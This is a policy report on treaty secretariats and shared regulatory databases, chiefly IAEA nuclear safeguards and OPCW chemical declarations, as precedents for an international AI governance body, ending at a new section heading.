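# Precedents for international AI governance bodies: treaty secretariats and shared regulatory databases in other technologies

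## What treaty secretariats and shared databases do, and why AI is compared with them

A treaty secretariat is the permanent staff that serves the states belonging to a treaty. It organises their meetings, keeps their records and, in a few cases, sends out inspectors. Many secretariats also run a shared regulatory database, where states store or exchange technical data, legal decisions or reports under agreed rules. Governments have built such arrangements for nuclear material, industrial chemicals, nuclear tests, money laundering, bank accounts, genetically modified organisms, radio frequencies and civil aviation. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and AI companies have pointed to several of them as models for an international body to govern artificial intelligence. The most popular model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that inspects civilian nuclear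 sites.

### How the parts fit together

A treaty binds only the states that join it, known as its parties. The parties meet periodically in a body usually called the conference of the parties or meeting of the parties, where they settle questions the treaty text left open.

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), a treaty on trade in living genetically modified organisms, is a short example of how a treaty, its secretariat and a shared database work together. Each party must post its biosafety laws and final import decisions to a database called the Biosafety Clearing-House, and must report periodically on what it has done to carry out the treaty. The meeting of the parties decides how often they report, what form the reports take and how the database operates. The secretariat, which the protocol shares with its parent convention, convenes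 the first meeting and circulates the names of the national authorities responsible in each country. The meeting therefore gets its authority from the treaty, and the secretariat gets its authority from the meeting. National governments supply the information, and the secretariat has no power to make them file it.

The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, concluded that how much a meeting of parties can decide under an environmental agreement depends on the terms of the treaty. Some meetings decide by consensus, some by majority, and some by an opting-out procedure, under which a decision applies to every party that does not object. Meetings may also adopt non-binding texts in the hope that states will follow them.

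Secretariats vary just as much. InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties, minimally defines a secretariat as a body that arranges and services meetings and helps parties coordinate. The climate secretariat's staff also maintain the registry of national pledges under the Paris Agreement and help review the climate data that parties report, according to the UNFCCC's *About the secretariat*.

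The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) goes further still, with a Technical Secretariat that carries out verification and has its own inspectorate. *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the secretariat's staff to take instructions from any government, but places the secretariat under a conference of all member states and an Executive Council of 41 of them. The secretariat drafts the budget, the council submits it and the conference adopts it. The conference also approves the annual programme of work, which, the OPCW explains, determines how many inspections take place that year. Member states therefore collectively control the number of inspections, although no government may instruct the inspectors.

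The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has members and a secretariat but no founding treaty. Its standards take effect through political pressure and national law.

### The vocabulary of money and compliance

Treaty secretariats usually get most of their money from assessed contributions, which are compulsory annual payments by each member on an agreed scale. The OPCW uses the United Nations scale, adjusted for slight differences in membership between the two organisations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member loses its vote once its arrears (overdue contributions) reach the amount it owed for the preceding two full years, unless the conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond its control. The convention also says that no member can be deprived of its membership, so a persistent non-payer remains a member without a vote.

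Voluntary contributions are money that donors give outside the compulsory budget, often for a purpose they choose. The convention sets up a voluntary fund to assist members. Cost recovery means charging users what a service costs to provide. Under the Cartagena Protocol, for example, an importing country may require whoever notifies it of a shipment to pay for the risk assessment.

A declaration is a report that a state must file about its own activities, materials or facilities. Verification means checking a declaration against independent evidence such as inspections, samples or sensors. Some arrangements rely instead on peer review, in which experts from other states assess one state's laws and practice. The FATF uses peer review followed by listing, which means publicly naming the states it considers deficient. Banks and governments elsewhere then treat those states with more caution.

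Referral, the most severe of these steps, means passing a case to a body that can impose penalties, usually the UN Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council first consults the state concerned and may ask it to fix the problem by a set date. If that fails, the council can inform all members, bring the matter to the conference or recommend measures. In cases of particular gravity and urgency, it takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The much gentler Cartagena Protocol calls for "cooperative procedures" on compliance, which must include offers of advice or assistance.

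### Four kinds of database

The systems called "databases" have little in common. The OPCW collects confidential declarations about chemicals and chemical plants, which its staff use to plan and carry out inspections. The Biosafety Clearing-House is a public record of countries' rules and decisions on modified organisms. The Egmont Group, an association of national financial intelligence units, runs a secure system that the units use to send each other information about suspicious transactions. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, keeps a register of frequencies, and properly recording a frequency gives it a right to international protection against interference from later users.

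These differences affect why a state files. A satellite operator that wants a frequency protected has a reason to make sure its government registers it, but a government that declares a chemical plant gets no such direct benefit and may be inspected. Anyone who proposes a registry for AI has to choose between these designs, and few of the early proposals made that choice.

### Where the comparison with AI came from

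On 22 May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post on future AI systems far more capable than people. It argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. This authority would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect their systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The post suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable, and that companies could begin voluntarily before states made the rules compulsory. It did not say who would pay for the authority or who would see the information it gathered.

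Three weeks later António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. His reason was that the IAEA is "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also has some regulatory functions, "even if limited" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, June 2023). He added that only member states could create such a body.

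By July, Guterres had widened his list of possible models to three. *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delivered at the Council's first debate on AI, names the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets aviation standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. These bodies do very different jobs, and an organisation modelled on the IPCC would not carry out inspections like the IAEA's.

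In the same speech Guterres listed three reasons why governing AI would be complicated. The public already has access to powerful models. AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, can cross borders while leaving very little trace. Private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

The lack of trace is the most serious of these obstacles for any system of declarations. Inspectors can check a state's uranium declaration by weighing the material, but a copied file leaves nothing physical to measure. OpenAI's suggestion about computing power and energy is in effect an attempt to find a physical substitute. Private ownership looks like a smaller obstacle, since the OPCW already inspects commercial chemical plants.

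### What the first studies examined

The idea of an AI agency on nuclear lines was older than 2023, but the calls of that year produced a burst of writing about it. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, surveyed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them by function into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
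- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
- conducting joint research
- distributing benefits or access

Across the models, Maas and Villalobos recorded 35 institutions that writers usually cite and added 24 that the literature had mostly overlooked. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fall largely under enforcement, which they found to be an especially large group.

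Maas and Villalobos also collected the objections. Stewart argued that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems in the way they safeguard nuclear material, and that the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess how well prepared a country's regulators are, offer a better lesson. Drexel and Depp doubted that states would ever agree to such intense oversight. Sepasspour and Law pointed to how long the IAEA took to develop. States founded it in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a leading role in 1968. The stronger inspection powers of the Additional Protocol arrived only in 1997, forty years after the founding, which is a long time in AI. Overall, Maas and Villalobos concluded that most proposals were vague and did not specify the features an institution would need in order to work.

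Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects case studies by experts on ICAO, the IAEA, the IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN and the main international financial bodies. The company concluded that asking which functions AI needs is more useful than asking which institution fits it best. That is sensible advice, but it comes from a firm that any such body would regulate. Microsoft also expects overlapping institutions, which may well constrain a company less than one strong inspectorate would.

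*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) is the closest earlier work to a comparison of treaty bodies. It examines five security arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses, covering each one's purpose, its core powers, how states govern it, and what happened in a case of suspected non-compliance.

| Arrangement | Means of checking | Case of non-compliance |
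|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections, with reports to the UN Security Council | Iran's secret nuclear programme, exposed in 2002 |
| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arms | Mutual inspections, satellites, data exchange | Russia's halt to inspections in 2022 and suspension of New START in 2023 |
| OPCW | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria's use of chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
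| Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls | Exchange of information on transfers and refused licences; no inspections | Russia's obstruction of updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Annual reports by states on themselves; no inspections | The Soviet Biopreparat weapons programme, 1973 to 1991 |

Their first conclusion, that verification is essential, rests mainly on the biological case. Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people while the Soviet Union belonged to the convention, and the outside world learned of it from defectors. But an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's inspectors then found violations. These cases suggest that inspectors are better at confirming a breach than at discovering one. Confirmation is still very valuable, because the Security Council acted on Iran after the IAEA reported the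 violations.

Wasil and colleagues identify enforcement as the weak point. The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it, and Russian vetoes in the Security Council shielded Syria. The OPCW's members, however, could suspend Syria's rights within the organisation, and did so in 2021. Wasil and colleagues also found that both bodies reserve seats for technologically advanced states, balance the rest by region, and attract members by sharing peaceful uses of the technology. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus, a single state can block changes to the lists.

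They are less consistent about secrecy. They say in one place that the United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 because it would not catch cheats, and in another that it did so because the protocol threatened proprietary information. Both may be true, since a system can require companies to disclose more than they want to and still collect too little to expose a hidden programme.

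This work contains little about funding. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW's conference adopts its budget, that three full-time staff support the Biological Weapons Convention, and that continuous monitoring under the first START treaty may have been too expensive to keep. They do not examine who pays or what happens when a large contributor stops. Among the proposals that Maas and Villalobos collected, Chowdhury's is unusual in naming a source of funds, the AI companies.

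Data systems get similarly brief attention. Wasil and colleagues record that members of the Biological Weapons Convention must submit their reports by 15 April each year, but not how many do so or how the reports are used. Maas and Villalobos single out two databases as promising and little studied: the import and export records under the treaty on trade in endangered species, and a clearing-house for sharing the benefits of genetic resources. They do not describe how either works, and their seven models leave out organisations that mainly gather data, such as the World Meteorological Organization. Yet some of the proposals they review depend on such systems. Mulgan and others, for example, want a global database of AI incidents and a registry of crucial AI systems.

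Five questions cover what is missing: what must a state file, who can read it, how does anyone check that it is true, who pays for the staff and the system, and what happens to a state that files nothing, files something false or breaks the underlying rules? These questions apply equally to a frequency register and a nuclear inspectorate.

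## Nuclear material accounts and inspections at the IAEA

The IAEA checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. This work is called safeguards, and most of it resembles auditing. A state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, sends these accounts to the agency in Vienna and lets inspectors check them against the material it holds. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, have no such duty, although each has offered some civilian sites for inspection.

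### What a state files

The agreements follow a standard text from the early 1970s. Each state must first set up its own accounting system, usually under its nuclear regulator, which requires plant operators to measure and record the nuclear material they hold. The agency audits these national accounts rather than building a separate set from scratch.

The regulator divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas". Each is a space, such as a reactor building or a fuel workshop, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The state gives the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors can decide where to take measurements and put cameras. It then files three kinds of report for each area:

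- **Inventory change reports** list every receipt, shipment, gain and loss during a month. They are due within 30 days of the month's end.
- **Physical inventory listings** record every batch present when the operator stops to count and measure the whole stock, normally once a year.
- **Material balance reports** set the stock that the books predict against the stock that the operator found. They are due within 30 days of the stocktake, with the listing attached.

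States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of these duties.

A state that moves plutonium on 1 March need not report it until 30 April, but the IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month. Reports alone would arrive too late to meet that goal, so inspectors visit the most sensitive plants much more often than once a year.

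### The balance, and why large plants strain it

The material balance report comes down to one sum:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The agency judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

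The calculation below is for two hypothetical sites. The larger has about the yearly throughput that Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed for. That plant would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

| Plutonium, kg | Small store | Large reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40.0 | 600 |
| Plus receipts | 25.0 | 8,000 |
| Minus shipments | 20.0 | 7,900 |
| Stock the books predict | 45.0 | 700 |
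| Minus closing stock, as measured | 44.9 | 690 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **0.1** | **10** |
| Measurement error, at 1% of receipts | 0.25 | 80 |

At the small store, a missing 8 kg would be obvious at once. The large plant has a discrepancy of 10 kg, more than a significant quantity, but inspectors can conclude almost nothing from it because the measurements are uncertain by 80 kg. The uncertainty arises because plutonium sticks to pipes, goes out with waste and sits in tanks that are hard to measure exactly. A discrepancy of zero would be no more reassuring, because a measurement error could hide a theft.

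If the agency wants a 95% chance of detecting a loss and accepts a false alarm in 5% of balances, the loss must be at least about 3.3 times the standard error, assuming errors are normally distributed. With a standard error of 80 kg, that is 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. For the agency to detect a loss of 8 kg equally reliably, the operator would have to cut the standard error to about 0.03% of receipts.

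Drawing up the balance every month lowers the detectable loss to about 22 kg, because the same 1% error on a twelfth of the receipts comes to less than 7 kg. But a thief could take a little each month without triggering the alarm, and a badly calibrated instrument would repeat its error in every balance.

In 2003 Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had 206 kg less plutonium than expected from its accounts, about 3% of all it had separated since 1977. Recalculation later cut the gap to 59 kg, which is still seven significant quantities. Nobody showed that any plutonium had left the site, but nobody could rule that out from the accounts.

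### Inspections and the yearly conclusion

Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and identify items, weigh containers, and measure radiation to check what is inside. They also send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. Since they cannot measure everything, they pick items at random, checking enough of them to have a set probability of detecting that a significant quantity is missing.

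Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. While they stay intact, the agency can treat its last measurement as still valid, which it calls "continuity of knowledge". If that continuity is lost, the agency has to establish the stock again. At the largest plants, inspectors also rely on continuous monitoring and a near-permanent presence to make up for the weakness of the material balance.

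The IAEA carries out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year, according to John Carlson and John Tilemann in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times, September 2026). Tilemann was chief of staff to two former heads of the agency.

A state keeps some control over this process. It can reject individual inspectors. In 2023, Iran rejected several of the agency's most experienced ones. The agency may ask for a "special inspection" at a site the state has not declared, but it has hardly ever done so. When it demanded one at two North Korean waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

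Once a year the secretariat draws a conclusion about each state and reports it to the board of governors, a body of 35 member states. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the secretariat can conclude at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It needs the wider access provided by the Additional Protocol to conclude that *all* nuclear material did.

### What the Additional Protocol added after Iraq

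The distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one came out of a failure in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, and that some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly. They had checked the declared material in the declared buildings and found the accounts broadly in order, but they had done little to check whether Iraq had declared everything.

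The board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997 to close this gap. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research (even if it involves no nuclear material), manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working.

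Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the dust. A single particle may show that someone handled uranium there and how enriched it was, so removing the evidence from a secret workshop is much harder than falsifying its records.

This works at places a state never declared. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board refers to undeclared locations in Iran where the agency detected nuclear material. Inspectors still needed a reason to look there, and some of their leads came from foreign intelligence services.

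The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but a state that wants to hide something can decline. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during a dispute.

### Who can read the files

Most of what states file is secret. The standard agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and forbids it to pass on what it learns under the agreement, with two exceptions. It may give the board the specific information the board needs, and it may publish summaries if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. A state can also insist that inspectors read especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. Under the Additional Protocol, a state may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect trade secrets, as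 long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

Outsiders therefore cannot check the accounts. They depend on the agency's short annual public statement and on the reports about contested cases that regularly reach journalists within hours of going to the board.

By contrast, states choose whether to take part in the agency's Incident and Trafficking Database, set up in 1995, and more than 140 do. It covers lost, stolen and smuggled nuclear and radioactive material, from uranium to medical sources. Each state names a contact who reports incidents on a form. The agency circulates the details to the other participants and publishes only totals and trends.

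States have reported more than 4,000 incidents since 1993. Inspectors do not look for unreported incidents, so a country with many entries may simply have better border detectors or a more candid government. States report incidents because they want to hear about a missing radioactive source before it reaches their own territory.

### Who pays

Members share the agency's regular budget through assessed contributions. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), a proposal for 2026, allocates €172.4 million of a €439.0 million total (39%) to safeguards. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) has complained that safeguards take most of the regular budget, which these figures contradict.

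The agency starts its calculation from the United Nations scale. It raises the largest payer's rate from 22% to 25%, keeps the 21 smallest payers at 0.001%, and multiplies every other rate by about 0.962 so that the total is 100%. For the non-safeguards programmes, the largest payer owes about €67 million and the smallest payers owe less than €2,700 each.

The IAEA divides safeguards costs under a separate rule. Poorer members long received partial relief from inspection costs, an arrangement the agency calls "shielding", and richer members covered the difference. The agency has been phasing this out since 2006. The 2026 scale still labels 122 states as shielded, but many of them already pay their full rate. Only one group still gets relief, and it pays 88% of its normal rate, a share that rises each year until the end of a 25-year transition. Thirty-two "unshielded" states cover the shortfall,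 and 26 others pay exactly their normal share.

For decades the large contributors have also held the total budget down. Carlson and Tilemann describe in The Korea Times how a group of mainly Western contributors pressed UN bodies to accept "zero real growth" from the 1980s and later "zero nominal growth", under which inflation cuts the budget's real value every year. To fill the gap, the agency turned to voluntary contributions, which now fund much of its help to developing countries and its work on protecting nuclear material from theft. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) calls nuclear security "overly reliant" on such money and warns that safeguards will probably need more funds because the amount of material to inspect keeps growing. Even so, the EU accepted another flat budget for the sake of consensus.

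Carlson and Tilemann warn that voluntary donors could gain too much influence over the agency's priorities. The risk is greatest for an inspectorate, since states will accept its findings only if they believe that nobody has paid to influence them.

### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

Even with an approved budget, the IAEA can run short of cash if members pay late. In September 2023, members owed more than €200 million and 44% of them were in arrears, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that within a month he might be unable to pay staff. The only comparable episode he could name was in 1995.

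By November 2025 Grossi was again describing a serious shortage of cash. The European Union blamed late payment in its *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025), noting that all EU members had paid in full. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), delivered in May, it put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, and called the increase unprecedented. The 2023 figure was higher, but it was a September total and so included current dues that many states pay late in the year. Most of the 2026 amount was already overdue from the year before.

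In June 2026 Grossi told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. He also warned that without large payments it would fail to meet its legal obligations, which include inspections. The European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) reports that more than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, including those with the largest bills. The United States and China, the two largest payers, together owe 45% of the budget, and Carlson and Tilemann found that both had increasingly paid late.

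The IAEA did not shut down in August. Inspectors were working in Iran in mid-September, so the agency must have received some money or postponed other spending. But Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as "ongoing" that month. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) discussed US limits on funding for two leading non-proliferation agencies, part of a wider pattern of the US withholding money from international bodies. The shortage had therefore probably not ended by December 2026, although the agency was still operating.

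The IAEA has little protection against unpaid contributions. The secretariat has proposed raising its cash reserve to a twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million, which would cover less than a third of the amount outstanding in May. As at the OPCW, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions, and it faces no other penalty.

Carlson and Tilemann credit this rule with preventing long defaults so far. But it does little to prevent late payments. A member responsible for a quarter of the budget can owe almost half the agency's yearly income and still vote.

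### From the board to the Security Council: the case of Iran

The agency's statute sets out the response when accounts and inspections indicate a breach. Inspectors report to the director general, who informs the board. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off technical help and suspend the state's membership privileges.

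Under the standard agreement, the board may report a state to the Council if it finds that the agency *cannot verify* that no material has been diverted. The board does not need proof that material has gone to a weapon, so a state cannot avoid a report simply by denying inspectors access.

Iran has been through this procedure twice. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group exposed its nuclear programme and pointed to an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The construction broke no rule, because Iran's agreement at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors who followed up in 2003 found that Iran had imported and processed uranium for years without reporting it, which was a clear breach.

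The IAEA board waited while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported the case to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the Natanz enrichment site became public.

Sanctions helped bring Iran to an agreement in 2015. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, recounts how Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, and how the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Until then the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. From 2019 Iran exceeded them step by step. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, but by June 2025 Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. That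 stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA's Grossi to Iran* (2025) reports that Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency and requiring official approval for any inspection. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Chief Gets Special Police Protection over Threats* reports that an elite Austrian unit began guarding Grossi that August because of threats.

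In September 2025 the UN sanctions on Iran that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted came back into force. Britain, France and Germany had triggered a "snapback" clause, which restored the sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The drafters had designed the clause this way so that no veto could block the sanctions' return. Russia and China disputed the snapback's validity.

Some inspections resumed, and the IAEA (2025) announced that by November 2025 inspectors had visited many of the sites that the bombs had not hit. Renewed fighting stopped all field work in the country in February 2026. Inspectors made a routine visit to the Bushehr nuclear power station in early June. That month, the IAEA (2026) acknowledged that it had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites. It had not been able to verify the 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for a year.

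The board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, fifteen months after finding the country non-compliant. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, called this an escalation but thought real action unlikely because Russia and China, Iran's allies, hold vetoes. The Russian Federation (2025) had already told the board that nothing in the agency's reporting called for a resolution. It is also unclear what the Council could usefully add, since the old UN sanctions are formally back in place.

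The referral did not reopen the sites. In November, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported Iran's position that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. This objection is self-serving but hard to dismiss, because the board is entitled to the information it needs and the United States, which bombed the sites, sits on the board. *IAEA Calls on Iran to 'Re-Engage' as West Pressures It With Resolution* (Algemeiner, 2026) names the United States as the leader of a push for a board resolution in June.

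Grossi maintains that inspections need not wait for a political settlement. In September he insisted that Iran's treaty obligations "do not disappear", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Sounds Alarm on Iran's Nuclear Program*. By mid-November, Bushehr was the only site in Iran that inspectors had returned to since June. They had never been inside an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the war; their first visit was due on the day the bombing started. Rey Maté (2026) reports in *El OIEA denuncia que lleva más de un año sin verificar* that the agency was complaining publicly of "no cooperation".

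### Did the agency fail?

Critics can use this history to make a serious case against the IAEA. Inspectors visited Iraq for years without noticing its secret programme, and they learned about Iran's Natanz site from exiles. Two findings of non-compliance did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to nearly weapons grade, and nobody outside the country can now say with confidence where that uranium is.

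The agency's defenders usually say that its job is to detect breaches and that governments must act on them. Wasil points out that enforcement then depends on what individual states want, above all the great powers. Iran's case from 2003 to 2018 fits this account fairly well. Inspectors documented the breach, the board reported it, the Council imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted limits that the agency could check. The arrangement broke down after a government withdrew from it.

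This defence does not cover Iraq, where detection failed. The board acknowledged that failure when it rewrote the rules, although it left each state free to refuse the new ones. The defence also does not describe the period since June 2025. The agency's traditional goal for highly enriched uranium, as for plutonium, is to detect a diversion within about a month, but by November 2026 it had not seen Iran's stock for seventeen months. Bombing and Iran's refusal of access caused that gap, and no accounting method could have prevented it. The agency can still warn the Security Council that it cannot verify the uranium, but it cannot say whether Iran has moved the material or left it under the rubble.

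## Chemical industry declarations at the OPCW

The OPCW, based in The Hague, has to monitor an ordinary industry, whereas nuclear inspectors count a few materials at a limited number of sites. Thousands of private plants that produce flame retardants, inks, plastics and pesticides also handle the ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas, or could easily do so. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds states rather than firms, so it applies to these plants through national law. Each member must criminalise what the treaty prohibits and appoint a "national authority", an office that collects data from companies and deals with the OPCW.

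### Which chemicals count

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three lists, called schedules. The Federal Register (1999), the US government's journal of regulations, lists the criteria as toxicity, past use in war and commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in modest amounts. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that plastics makers now use on a huge scale.

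States must also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, even harmless ones. According to the Federal Register, the aim is to identify facilities capable of producing weapons agents or their ingredients.

The smaller and more dangerous the product, the lower the threshold and the shorter the warning before an inspection. The last column uses figures from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), which reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries during 2025.

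| Category | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Minimum notice | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nearly all production | All declared facilities | 24 hours | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 130 |

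The schedules determine what a state must declare, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or uses to harm people. Chlorine, which Syrian forces dropped on towns in cylinders, is not on any schedule. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. The OPCW's director-general replied that the convention covers any such use, and described epibatidine as more toxic than VX. Yet a laboratory could make many lethal doses of it while staying far below any declaration threshold.

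Members can update the schedules, but slowly. An attacker used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Members added the Novichok group and some other chemicals in 2019, in the first update to the schedules, and the new entries took effect in June 2020.

### One factory's data, from the firm to The Hague

If a British factory started making 12 tonnes a year of dimethyl methylphosphonate, a flame retardant that can also be used to make sarin, it would be subject to both declaration and inspection. The chemical is in Schedule 2, and its thresholds are 1 tonne for declaration and 10 tonnes for inspection.

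The firm reports to the British national authority, which is part of DESNZ, the energy ministry, and has its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) sets out the forms and deadlines for the rest of the journey:

1. By early November, Britain files a forecast of what the plant will make in the coming year and when. If the firm later plans something extra, Britain must declare it at least five days before the work begins.
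2. By the end of the following March, Britain files the actual figures. They cover the amounts the plant produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, the purpose of the production, and the plant's capacity.
3. The national authority adds up the figures for the whole country and lists imports and exports of each Schedule 2 chemical by trading partner.
4. It sends the package to The Hague. The OPCW's declaration software encrypts the files, and the authority can transmit them through a secure exchange system or have a diplomat deliver them. Paper is still acceptable, and if the paper and electronic versions differ, the paper version prevails.

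The secretariat can then compare Britain's reported exports with the imports the buyers' governments report, which is one of the few checks it can make without a site visit. The two figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different customs rules, and the handbook has a 26-page annex on resolving the discrepancies.

Within a year of the first declaration, inspectors visit the factory for up to 96 hours. They check that it is making no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches the declaration and that none of the product has gone to a forbidden use. They follow the pipes from the raw materials store to the reactors and the waste tanks, read production records and take samples. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they do not try to account for every kilogram. For Schedule 3 plants they could not, because states report production only in broad ranges, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes.

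Inspectors visit most declared plants very rarely. Members declare more than 4,000 sites in the "other organic chemicals" category, so at 130 visits a year the average site would be inspected about once every thirty years. The convention also limits each country's inspections of Schedule 3 and other organic plants to three a year plus 5% of the sites it has declared in those categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year, and one with 340 reaches the maximum. A country with 2,000 can therefore have only 1% of them inspected each year.

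India's National Authority CWC recorded 20 such inspections, the maximum allowed under the cap, in both 2014 and 2017, and 19 in each of five other years between 2012 and 2024. Because of the cap, the countries with the largest chemical industries have the smallest share of their plants inspected, which suits their companies but makes little sense as a way of finding weapons.

### Protecting company secrets

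Firms accept inspectors partly because the convention restricts what happens to their data. A state can mark anything it files as confidential, and the OPCW then handles it as restricted, protected or highly protected. Staff see only what they need for their work. The most sensitive plans can stay locked up at the factory, where inspectors read them during a visit.

Any member government may ask for the list of declared Schedule 2 plants. For the British factory, it would learn the owner, address, main activities and name of the chemical, but not the output or capacity. The public gets only general information.

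OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, but their duty not to disclose secrets has no end date. If a member alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate, and can discipline the person responsible and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The convention exempts the organisation itself from liability, so a company that loses a trade secret through an inspector cannot claim damages from the OPCW.

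These rules target careless or corrupt staff, but the greater danger probably comes from governments. In 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. The director-general warned that a successful attack of that type could give outsiders full control of the organisation's systems.

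### Chemical signatures and designated laboratories

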